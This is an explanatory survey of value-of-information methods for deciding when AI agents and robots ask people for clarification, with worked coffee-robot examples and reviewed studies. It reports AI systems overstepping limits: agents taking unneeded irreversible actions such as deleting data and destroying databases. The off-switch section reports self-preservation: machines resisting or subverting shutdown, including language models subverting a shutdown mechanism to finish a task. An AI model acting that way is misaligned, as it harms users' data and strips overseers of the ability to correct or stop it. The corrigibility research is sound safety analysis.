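Suppose the robot has a belief $b$ about what its owner wants, and $U(a, \theta)$ is the reward for action $a$. If it acts now, the best it can expect is $\max_a \mathbb{E}_b[U(a,\theta)]$. If it asks a question $q$ and hears the answer $m$, its belief changes to $b_m$, and it can choose the best action for that new belief. The value of information is the expected improvement:

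$$\text{VOI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_m\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}_{b_m}[U(a,\theta)]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_b[U(a,\theta)]$$

The robot should ask when the value of the answer exceeds the cost of asking, $c$. This value can't be negative if the robot interprets answers correctly, because it could ignore the answer and act as it would have without asking. The value is zero when no possible answer would change the robot's choice.

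Let a detour around the laptop cost 2. The direct path costs nothing if the owner doesn't mind, and 10 if the owner does. At a 20% chance that the laptop matters, the direct path has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2, the same as the detour. With an answer in hand, the robot would take the detour only when it needed to, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The answer is therefore worth 1.6. The same calculation for other probabilities gives:

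| Chance that the laptop matters | Uncertainty (entropy) | Best choice without asking | Its expected cost | Expected cost after an answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 bits | Direct path | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 0.72 bits | Either | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.00 bit | Detour | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | Detour | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The answer is worth most at 20%, where the two paths are equally good, even though the robot is most uncertain at 50%. At 50% the detour is already clearly the better choice, and an answer would only sometimes let the robot skip it. An answer at 80% is worth a quarter as much as one at 20%, although the robot is equally uncertain in both cases. If the penalty for asking is 1.2, the robot should ask at 20% and take the detour without asking at 50%. No threshold on uncertainty can produce that behaviour, because any threshold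 low enough to trigger a question at 20% would also trigger one at 50%.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) also object in *Value of Information* that confidence thresholds for language-model agents need tuning for each task and don't adjust for differing stakes. They replaced the threshold with a value-of-information rule and tested it on 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with gains of up to 1.36 points of utility when asking questions carried a high penalty.

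### What a question costs

The rule also needs a value for $c$, and the number of questions is a crude measure. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) counts any optional request for input after the user's first message as an interruption, including requests for confirmation. It adds penalties for questions that are demanding or that the agent could have avoided. A language model scores the expected usefulness of each question as $v(q)$, and the penalty for avoidability is $1 - v(q)/10$. This penalty is zero for a question that scores 10 and 0.8, before weighting, for one that scores 2.

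Timing also affects how disruptive a question is. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, cites earlier experiments in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people worked and how long they took to recover. A question about the laptop probably disrupts the owner less while they are pouring the coffee than during a phone call.

On the other side of the comparison, an answer can be useful many times over. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that see the reward for an action only if they pay a fixed query cost. One of their methods sets the number of queries about a state in proportion to

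$$\frac{\text{episodes remaining} \times \text{VOI}}{c}$$

so the agent asks more when it will use the answer for longer. If an interruption costs the coffee robot's owner 3, no answer is worth that for a single trip, since the value never exceeds 1.6. But at a 5% chance that the laptop matters, an answer worth 0.4 a trip is worth 8 over twenty trips, provided that the robot would not learn the same thing some other way. This favours concept queries. "Yes, keep away from laptops" applies to every later trip, whereas a label on one path may say little about the next.

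### REVOIR

A coffee robot with two possible preferences and two paths can do this arithmetic exactly, but for requests in ordinary language, nobody can list all the intents or look up their probabilities. REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), instead prompts a language model for each quantity in the formula and needs no extra training.

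Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which exists as a 1947 film and several remakes. In the question-answering version, REVOIR works as follows:

1. The language model writes five hypotheses about what the user meant, such as "the original film" and "the 1994 remake".
2. It scores each hypothesis from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR scales the scores to add up to one and uses them as weights.
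3. It proposes five clarifying questions. For each question, it imagines the reply that a user with each of the five intents would give.
4. After each imagined reply, it revises the weights, drafts a new answer and rates that answer against the hypotheses. The weighted average of the ratings is the expected reward after asking.
5. REVOIR subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the reply. It asks the best question if the result is higher than the value of answering immediately.

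REVOIR's "VoI" can mislead readers who know the standard definition, because it is the total expected reward after an answer rather than the gain over acting now. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 10 before costs and there is a 20% chance that the laptop matters. The robot can then expect 8 by acting now and 9.6 after an answer, so REVOIR's "VoI" is 9.6 and the standard value is 1.6. Both lead to the same decision, because 9.6 − $c$ exceeds 8 exactly when 1.6 exceeds $c$.

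REVOIR also accounts for the possibility that the user will correct a wrong answer. Acting can then provide information too, so REVOIR adds to the value of acting the expected gain from a second attempt, minus the cost of the correction. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of the leading hypothesis. Suppose the coffee robot's owner is watching and can call out before any harm is done, so that a wrong start costs 3. If the chance of a wrong start is 20%, setting off on the direct path has an expected cost of 0.6. An answer from the owner would lower this to 0.4, so it is worth 0.2 instead of 1.6, and even a slight interruption may cost more than that.

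Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, with one language model as the user simulator and judge. They compared it with REIGN, a version that differs mainly in rewarding a reduction in uncertainty instead of a better answer. Another rival kept asking until uncertainty fell below a tuned threshold. ReAct, a common prompting method, lets the model reason in writing and decide for itself whether to ask. These are the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the most generous word allowances for REVOIR and REIGN:

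| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Correctness (0 to 1) | Questions plus corrections, if the user can correct | Correctness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Uncertainty threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| REIGN | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |

The comparison with REIGN is the most informative because the two methods differ almost entirely in what they assign value to. REIGN asked far more questions and gave slightly worse answers, as the calculation in the coffee robot example predicts. REVOIR was also the only method that needed less from the user once corrections were possible, but this depended on the allowance. With the tightest allowance, REVOIR asked half as many questions as it had without corrections, but the corrections raised the total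 slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

The differences in correctness are small. A model that received the right answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.619, so all the methods score within a narrow range. A vote over twenty ReAct samples scored 0.564 when the first answer was final, better than REVOIR, but it used more than three times as many tokens. REVOIR's lead was clearer with the larger models Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, where it gave more correct answers than every version of ReAct.

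More reasoning did not make the models better at deciding when to ask. GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above "low", and its answers improved little and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other reasoning models, and suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer instead of considering whether the request was clear.

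The second test, ADAPT, gives an agent cooking tasks in a simulated household, such as making an omelette for someone with hidden preferences like non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 59% of the preferences of users like those in its prompt examples and 56% for new users. A policy that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, so REVOIR must have stopped mainly because it estimated that further answers wouldn't improve the meal. Some of its lead came from the examples of other people's preferences. Without them, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked an eleventh as many questions as that agent.

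All the users in both tests were simulated. Nine people read logged conversations from CondAmbigQA and agreed with the simulated user's verdict on 72 of 89 answers. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Real users may correct an assistant less often than the simulated ones did, which matters for a method that relies on corrections instead of questions. REVOIR's results held up when the simulated user gave unhelpful replies a fifth of the time.

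REVOIR also evaluates only one question at a time, which can make an agent stop asking too soon. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the laptop matters and the owner's answers are right four times in five. A single "yes" raises the probability to 17%, still below the 20% at which the detour becomes worthwhile, so one answer would not change the robot's action and has a value of zero. Two independent answers of "yes" would raise it to 46%, and the robot would take the detour. A pair of answers is worth about 0.18, but a robot that values them one at a time will never ask the first question. Krueger and colleagues describe this problem for agents that choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. They propose estimating how many queries it would take to overturn the option that currently looks best, and comparing their total cost with the expected loss from committing now. In their experiments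 this method never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed better under changes in the query cost.

### Acting cautiously instead

The detour is a cautious action, one that turns out acceptably whichever hypothesis is true. *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) describes algorithms that look for such actions by optimising a robot's behaviour against several reward functions that all fit the human data, without trying to find the right one. The robot asks for more input when it is too uncertain about how to behave.

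Having a cautious option limits how much an AI system can gain by asking. The coffee robot can always take the detour for a penalty of 2, so it can never gain more than 2 from an answer about the laptop. If the penalty were only 0.2, the robot would have almost no reason to ask, however unsure it was.

Language models can take a similar detour by answering every reading of the question at once. Asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and two television versions. In the CondAmbigQA tests, its direct answers with some reasoning scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. The judge did not mark answers down for length, so the score doesn't account for the extra reading time. For a question about a film, that extra time is short, and a list may well be better than a clarifying question. But the method doesn't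 work for a request to book one flight or delete one folder.

### Irreversible and unavoidable outcomes

Corrections make questions less valuable only when the mistake can still be undone. Coffee in a keyboard can't be, so a wrong guess again means a loss of 10 instead of 3. The robot also has to be surer before it can skip the question when the stakes are higher. If a wrong guess means a loss of $L$ and the detour means a loss of 2, an answer is worth most when the chance that the laptop matters is $2/L$. That chance is 20% for a loss of 10 and 0.2% for a loss of 1,000, say because the laptop holds the only copy of a thesis. A robot that is 99.8% sure the owner doesn't mind would then still gain almost 2 from an answer.

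The gain cannot go above 2, because the robot can still take the detour. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore the strongest reason to ask when the cautious option gives up a lot. Suppose a user tells an agent to clear out the old project files, and the agent isn't sure whether "old" includes last year's. Deleting nothing is cautious but leaves the job undone, and a wrong deletion may be permanent, so asking can be worth nearly as much as the task itself.

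Learning from mistakes can't replace asking in such cases. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake is too serious, so the learner can try everything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash by driving superbly later. The paper describes an agent that asks a mentor for help when a situation is unlike any it has seen. Under standard assumptions, the agent does nearly as well as the mentor and needs less help over time.

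A value-of-information rule is useful only if the system recognises that an action is risky. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports on 65 unsafe actions by agents on software and computer tasks. Three quarters were irreversible, most commonly overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. None was necessary for the task. In 97% of cases the agent had acknowledged no risk before acting, so a rule based on the agent's own estimate of the damage would probably not have led it to ask.

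Some outcomes matter to the overseer but will happen whatever the system does, so asking about them is a waste of time. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor that forks only at its far end. The agent has to pass through every state before the fork, so knowing their rewards can't change its decisions. It should query only the two states after the fork. Similarly, if the owner insists on having coffee and every path to the owner's chair passes the laptop at the same distance, the robot has no reason to ask about that distance.

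### The off-switch argument

The same calculation is also used in AI safety to argue that an uncertain machine will accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with three options. It can carry out its plan immediately and bypass human control, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow the plan or switch the robot off. The plan is worth $U$ to the human, and having the robot off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to maximise the value to the human, but it is unsure what $U$ is.

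Suppose the robot gives the plan an 80% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and the human stops the plan only if it is harmful, the expected value is 0.8 × 5 = 4. Waiting is worth 2 more, which is the value of the information in the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational human, the robot never loses by waiting and strictly gains whenever it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

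People make mistakes, so whether the robot should wait depends on both its own confidence and the human's reliability. If the human in this example makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting is worth $4 - 6\varepsilon$, so it is better than acting only if $\varepsilon$ is below one third. A robot that is 98% sure of its plan would wait only for someone who errs less than 4% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes right not to wait for a human's decision, and an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the child an off switch.

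Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, since it would then have little idea which plan to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarizes this conclusion of the original paper as a fine balance, in which a robot that is too uncertain keeps waiting for the human and is too inefficient to be useful. The basic game also assumes that waiting has no downside. If each pause takes some of the human's time, a sufficiently confident robot will act without pausing, following the same rule that leads the coffee robot not to ask.

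*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) re-proves these results for a robot that learns from the human's stated preferences. When the human is not perfectly rational, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the human wants. A model that outputs a single best estimate, as standard neural networks do, does not represent this uncertainty.

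### When the machine stops asking

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes an early dispute over whether deference that depends on uncertainty is desirable or a flaw. Critics point out that the robot calculates the value of deferring with its own model, which may be wrong.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, builds a game in which a robot has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. One action has a true value of 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. The faulty robot calculates the −50 as +54. It therefore takes the action regardless of the human's instructions, and the loss of 50 in 5% of games outweighs everything the human could gain in the rest. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot also calculates that ignoring the switch is best for the human. A robot with a hard-coded response to the shutdown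 command does better, with an expected value of 0.9, unless it finds a way to avoid the states in which the human can give the command.

An overconfident starting belief can do similar damage even when the code has no errors. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns placing blocks. The person wants one of two shapes, and the robot thinks it is probably an L. The person actually wants the other shape, which at one point requires a block at the side, while for the L a block at the side or on top would work equally well. A robot that assumes the person is only trying to build efficiently treats a block at the side as two-to-one evidence against the L. If it started out 75% sure of the L, it is still 60% sure afterwards, and it completes the L. Whenever its initial confidence is above two thirds, it will complete the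 L no matter what the person builds.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac correct this by having the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the L could have made that clear by placing a block on top, so the robot concludes that a block at the side means the other shape. Asking the person would also settle the matter, but the game doesn't allow questions. Even if it did, a robot this confident might not ask.

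Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, applies even when the machine learns well. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People try to shut it down and point out that it doesn't yet know the colour. It asks, they tell it "red", and it carries on with red paperclips. The truthful answer didn't help because all the machine's hypotheses were about colour, and none of them was right about what people want. Yudkowsky adds that a capable machine could foresee this and would resist being shut down so that it could finish learning and then act.

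Under the asking rule, the machine stops asking when, as Yudkowsky puts it, "information value has dropped below cost of information". This is the right time to stop if the truth is among the machine's hypotheses. If it isn't, the machine stops just as readily, with no sign of a problem, like the two tank classifiers that agreed on the wrong answer at dusk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted a related gap in 2016. The robot in their game learns only from the human's decision, but a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

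Stuart Russell, a co-author of both 2016 papers, replied to Yudkowsky in the same exchange that a machine would become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero, which they should never do. He argued that the machine would act cautiously and ask permission until it had nothing left to learn. If its final estimate were off by only 0.1%, he added, people would still get nearly all of what they wanted, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky answered that no rule anyone can currently write down would end up that close. The two disagree mainly about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct. Russell's reply is sound for a machine with a broad and well-chosen set of hypotheses, but such a set is hard to guarantee even for an image classifier, so uncertainty alone looks like a weak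 safeguard for a powerful system.

Formal work since then has mostly added conditions to the original result. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down on request if, among other conditions, the agent knows everything the human has observed and the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examines cases where the human and the agent have different information. Letting them communicate never lowers the payoff they can expect, but limited communication can make the agent defer less often. An agent that can ask questions may therefore be more helpful but less likely to wait for approval.

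More fundamentally, the argument applies only to a machine that already aims to satisfy human preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such a machine a difficult open problem. Today's language models don't clearly have this aim. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

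Several researchers now propose that an agent shouldn't weigh a shutdown command against the value of its task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent separate objectives in a strict order of priority, so that it considers the task only after it has met the safety objectives. Benavoli and colleagues likewise give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over everything else. The coffee robot would then stop whenever its owner said "stop", however sure it was that the laptop didn't matter. But the owner would still have to notice the danger and speak up in time. To decide whether to ask about the laptop without being prompted, the robot needs to estimate what the answer is worth.

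## Choosing which concept to ask about

The coffee robot can use the value-of-information rule to decide whether a question is worth an interruption. But it may be unsure about the laptop, the tilt of the cup and the height above the table at once, and its owner may have patience for only one question, so the robot has to rank the concepts. Much of the research on ranking uses concept bottleneck models, in which each concept has a name and its effect on the output is easy to calculate.

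### A model with named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from its input, and then computes its output from those concepts alone. Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, give the example of a model that looks for melanoma in photographs of skin. With made-up figures for two of its concepts, it works like this:

> photograph → dots 50%, irregular blood vessels 80%, other concepts → melanoma 62%

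Suppose the model may give a verdict only when it is at least 90% sure. If it is only 62% sure, it has to abstain, but it can ask a dermatologist to check a concept. If the dermatologist says that the vessels are irregular, the model raises its probability for that concept from 80% to 100% and recalculates the chance of melanoma.

"Does this lesion have irregular vessels?" is a question about one case and doesn't test whether the model has the right concept of irregular vessels, but the ranking problem is the same. The coffee robot can substitute "the owner cares about the laptop" for "the vessels are irregular".

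### Uncertainty, influence and cost

A good question is about something the model doesn't know, has an answer that would change the output, and is cheap to answer. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, combine these in one score, adapted from Joren and colleagues:

$$\text{score} = \frac{q(1-q)\,|\Delta|}{c}$$

Here $q$ is the model's probability that the concept is present, $\Delta$ is the difference between the outputs with the concept present and absent, and $c$ is the penalty for asking. The factor $q(1-q)$ is largest when $q$ is 50% and zero when the model is certain.

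| Concept | $q$ | Melanoma if "yes" | Melanoma if "no" | Change | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dots | 0.5 | 67% | 57% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.025 |
| B: irregular vessels | 0.8 | 74% | 14% | 0.6 | 2 | 0.048 |

The model asks about the vessels first, although it is less uncertain about them and the question costs twice as much. The score multiplies $q(1-q)$ by $|\Delta|$ because the product is proportional to how far an answer is expected to move the output. A "yes" about the vessels has an 80% chance and moves the output by 12 points, while a "no" has a 20% chance and moves it by 48. The average movement is 19.2 points, or $2q(1-q)|\Delta|$. The score omits the 2, which doesn't affect the ranking.

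Joren and colleagues square the change in output, which turns the score into the variance of the prediction after an answer. Squaring favours influential concepts more strongly. Before accounting for costs, the vessels score about 4 times as high as the dots with the plain change and 23 times as high with the squared change.

The model has to recalculate the scores after each answer, because the influence of one concept can depend on another. If a model diagnosed melanoma only when it found both dots and irregular vessels, a "no" about the dots would reduce the score for the vessels to zero. Skirzyński and colleagues' procedure stops when the model's confidence is high enough for a verdict, when no remaining concept would change the output, or when the questions run out.

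In the example, neither answer about the vessels makes the model 90% certain. A rule that counted only whether the next answer would settle the case would give both questions a value of zero. The score still favors the vessels, because the answer could make it possible to reach a verdict with one more question. But the score also favors answers that change the model's output without changing what anyone does. When a model always has to give a verdict, Skirzyński and colleagues therefore use the probability that an answer would reverse it. That probability is 20% for the vessels, since a "no" lowers the probability of melanoma below 50%, and zero for the dots.

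### Questions chosen case by case

Early work on concept bottleneck models had people correct concepts in the same order for every input. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) chose the order separately for each input. Its score adds a concept's uncertainty to its influence and subtracts the cost of asking about it, with weights tuned on held-out data. A very uncertain concept can rank high even if it has no influence, because the score adds the two quantities, whereas the later score multiplies them.

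They tested the score on photographs of birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays. With five questions, it improved performance by 5 to 10% over competing methods of choosing questions. For the chest X-rays, they set the cost of a question at 1, 3 or 10 according to the expertise it required, and the score made better use of a fixed budget when it took these costs into account. An idealised method that used the correct diagnosis to pick questions did much better, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

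*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared six rules for ranking concepts. A person had to correct 43 randomly chosen concepts to halve the errors on the bird photographs, but only 12 when correcting the ones the model was least certain about. On photographs of skin disease, the best practical rule was to rank concepts by the expected change in the output, and its lead over random choice was smaller.

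The figures of 12 and 43 count "black wing" and "brown wing" as separate questions. A person would more naturally answer "What colour is the wing?" and settle the whole group at once. When the concepts were sorted into 28 such groups, choosing by uncertainty still helped, but by much less. Halving the errors took 7 groups chosen by uncertainty, compared with 11 chosen at random.

One answer can also reveal something about concepts that nobody asked about. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, has the model learn a set of typical profiles, such as "black all over". Suppose two profiles are equally likely, and that a black crown and a black throat each have a 90% chance under one and a 10% chance under the other. Before any question, the throat has a 50% chance of being black. If a person confirms that the crown is black, the first profile rises to 90% and the black throat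 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. In general, the weight of profile $k$ after an answer is

$$\pi_k' = \frac{\pi_k L_k}{\sum_l \pi_l L_l}$$

where $\pi_k$ is its weight beforehand and $L_k$ is the probability of the answer under that profile. With five corrections, Park's model went from 72.4% to 96.9% accuracy on the birds, while a standard model went from 67.3% to 76.8%. Both asked about whichever concept was closest to 50%, so the advantage came from making more of each answer. In a model like this, the influence of a question should include what the answer implies about other concepts.

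These bird results probably overstate what a real person could contribute. The usual version of the data gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote. In one example from Chauhan and colleagues, the system asks about the shape of a bird's wings, which are closed, and the colour under its tail, which is in shadow. The simulated answer comes from the species' labels, but a person looking at the same photograph might not be able to tell.

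Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the exercise with the original labels for each photograph, using 25 species. Correcting up to ten concepts raised accuracy only from 39.6% to 42.5%, although correcting all 312 raised it to 70.6%. In a melanoma model with seven concepts labelled by clinicians, however, correcting up to five raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%.

### Experts who make mistakes

Ranking by uncertainty has a weakness, as the example of the closed wings suggests. Whatever makes a concept hard for the model to detect often makes it hard for the person to detect too.

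Bayes' rule gives a simple correction to the score when the person may answer wrongly. If they answer correctly with probability $r$, whatever the truth, the expected movement in the output is multiplied by $2r - 1$. Suppose the dermatologist is always right about the dots but only 75% reliable on the vessels. The score for the vessels is then 0.048 × 0.5 = 0.024, just below the 0.025 for the dots, so the model should ask about the dots first. At 50% reliability, the score is zero because the answer gives no information.

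Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, have the model learn from examples of a person's answers when that person is likelier to be right. The ideal version of their rule asks about a concept only if

$$P(\text{model wrong}) > P(\text{person wrong}) + \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the cost of asking. With a cost of 0.1, a model with a 30% chance of error should consult someone who errs 10% of the time, but not someone who errs 25% of the time.

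For one photograph of a sparrow, the model asked about only five of 112 concepts, including the underparts, which were partly behind blades of grass, and the back, which was hardly visible. Across the bird data, asking error-prone simulated people about concepts gave no advantage in identifying the species. That may be the right outcome when the available expert has little to add.

Ignoring human error can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that even slightly inaccurate corrections caused a pronounced additional loss. Even correct answers may not improve the model's final answers much. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts and lay people made two or three corrections each on average. The concepts often became more accurate, but the models' final answers did not improve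 correspondingly. The participants themselves chose which concepts to correct, so the study doesn't show how well a ranking rule would have done.

### A reward model with ten concepts

In the examples so far, the model had finished training, and each answer helped with one case. A model can also ask questions while it is still learning. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a reward model, which scores a language model's answers by how much people would like them. Developers use these scores to train language models, but an ordinary reward model doesn't explain its scores.

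Their version rates each answer on ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. It then combines the ratings into a reward:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\, c_k(x, y)$$

$c_k$ is the rating of answer $y$ on concept $k$, and the weight $w_k$ depends on the prompt $x$, so readability might count for more in a children's story than in a legal question. The model also estimates the uncertainty of each rating.

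A question takes the form "Which of these two answers is more truthful?" Each pair of answers allows ten such questions, and the data set has almost 64,000 prompts with four answers each, so labelling everything would be expensive. The model therefore picked 320 questions at a time and retrained after each batch. Laguna and colleagues compared four rules for picking them:

| Rule | What it selects | How fast the concepts became accurate |
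|---|---|---|
| Random | Any pair of answers and any concept | Baseline |
| Variance | The comparisons with the most uncertain ratings | Little different from random |
| Influence | Concepts that would change the reward most, with a small bonus for variance | Second fastest |
| Expected information gain | Comparisons on which plausible versions of the model disagree | Fastest |

Expected information gain is the fall in uncertainty that the model can expect from an answer. For a yes-or-no label it is

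$$H\big(\mathbb{E}[p]\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big]$$

where $p$ is the prediction of one plausible version of the model, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the versions and $H$ is entropy. Suppose one version gives a 90% chance that the first answer is more truthful, and another gives 10%. Their average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each version is fairly sure, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. The gain is 0.53 bits, because the label would favour one version over the other. If both versions say 50%, the average is the same but the gain is zero. The two answers may simply be equally truthful, and a label would not help to decide between the versions.

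The model predicted which answer people would prefer about equally well under all four rules, even when it had learned the concepts better. This is surprising, because Laguna and colleagues calculated the preference labels as a weighted sum of the same ten concept scores, so knowing the concepts should have helped. A likely reason is that the model also trained directly on the preference labels and could learn to predict them without getting each concept right. Learning the concepts better did give a more accurate account of why the model preferred an answer.

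A judge based on OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied all the concept labels and no people took part, so the experiment shows how quickly a reward model can learn to match one language model's judgments of honesty or helpfulness. The gain from extra concept labels disappeared when the reward model used text representations from Llama 3 instead of Llama 2. Laguna and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's training data included the data set.

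### Why training and use need different rules

Shin and colleagues found that uncertainty was a good guide to which concept to ask about when identifying birds, but Laguna and colleagues found it a poor guide for reward models. This difference makes sense because the answers serve different purposes. When a finished model has to identify a bird whose wings are closed in the photograph, someone who knows the wing shape can supply the missing information. During training, the same answer is nearly useless, because the model can't learn to recognise a wing shape from a photograph that doesn't show it. A label on a clear photograph that different versions of the model disagree about would help more, because it would change how the model handles later birds.

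A rule for use therefore measures how much the answer would change this output, while a rule for training measures how much the answer would teach the model about other cases. The coffee robot needs to learn about other cases from the answer to avoid asking about the laptop on every trip.

### Asking how much a feature matters

A robot can know that a feature is present without knowing how much its owner cares about it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses information gain to choose questions about how important features are.

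In their example, Alice is setting up an assistant that buys flights. She would pay \$5 to avoid a stop and \$3 to avoid flying overnight. She first tells the assistant to minimise the price, sees it choose a \$6 flight with a stop, and adds a penalty for stops. It now picks the \$7 nonstop flight she wants, so she thinks she has finished. But she forgot to mention overnight flights, and on another day the assistant buys one because it is cheaper.

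Alice's instructions showed only that the \$7 flight was the best of the original options. To learn about overnight flights, the assistant has to ask about flights she would not have chosen. It offers her two scoring rules that ignore stops. One leads to a \$6 overnight flight and the other to an \$8 daytime flight. Alice picks the second rule, so avoiding a night in the air must be worth at least \$2 to her.

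Mindermann and colleagues also developed feature queries, in which the user sets the weight of one or a few features, perhaps with a slider, while the system fixes the rest. The system chooses which features the user sets and what weights to give the others, to make the answer as informative as possible. The fixed weights affect how much the system can learn from the answer. If they include a heavy penalty for stops, the \$7 nonstop flight might be the best choice whatever Alice says about overnight flights.

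They tested the method with simulated users on flights described by 20 features and on a navigation task. Users who repeatedly chose from a few scoring rules soon gave the system more useful information than users who picked the best from the full list. After as few as five questions, the system made better choices in new situations. Choosing questions by information gain worked better than choosing them at random, especially later on, when little uncertainty remained and a random question was likely to miss it.

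The method can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment. If all of Alice's original options had been daytime flights, no choice among them could have revealed her dislike of overnight ones. Mindermann and colleagues did not test whether real people can answer these questions accurately.

### Regret without probabilities

All these rules need probabilities, and a robot in a new home may have no sound basis for them. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, require only a lower and an upper bound on each reward. The regret of a plan is how much worse it turns out than the best plan would have been. The system calculates the largest regret each plan could have within the bounds, and chooses the plan for which this is smallest:

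$$\min_{f}\ \max_{r}\ \Big[\max_{g} V(g, r) - V(f, r)\Big]$$

$V(f, r)$ is the value of plan $f$ if the true rewards are $r$, and $g$ is the best plan for those rewards.

Suppose the coffee robot knows only that its owner assigns a penalty between 0 and 10 to going near the laptop, and a penalty of 2 to the detour. The direct path could be 8 worse than the detour if the laptop penalty is 10, while the detour could be at most 2 worse if the laptop penalty is 0, so the robot plans to take the detour. It asks whether the laptop penalty is at least 5, the middle of the range. If the answer is yes, the detour is certainly the best choice, so the largest possible regret is zero and the robot can stop without learning the exact penalty. If the answer is no, the regret could still be 2, and the robot may ask whether the penalty is at least 2.5.

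Few people could put a number on how much they dislike a cup being near a laptop. Regan and Boutilier point out that the system can instead ask them to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble.

When many rewards are unknown, the system also has to decide which one to ask about. A simple rule is to ask about the reward with the widest bounds. The rule that worked best multiplies that width by how often the reward would apply under either the current plan or the plan that would make the current one look worst. Under this rule, the system doesn't ask about a reward that affects neither plan, however uncertain it is.

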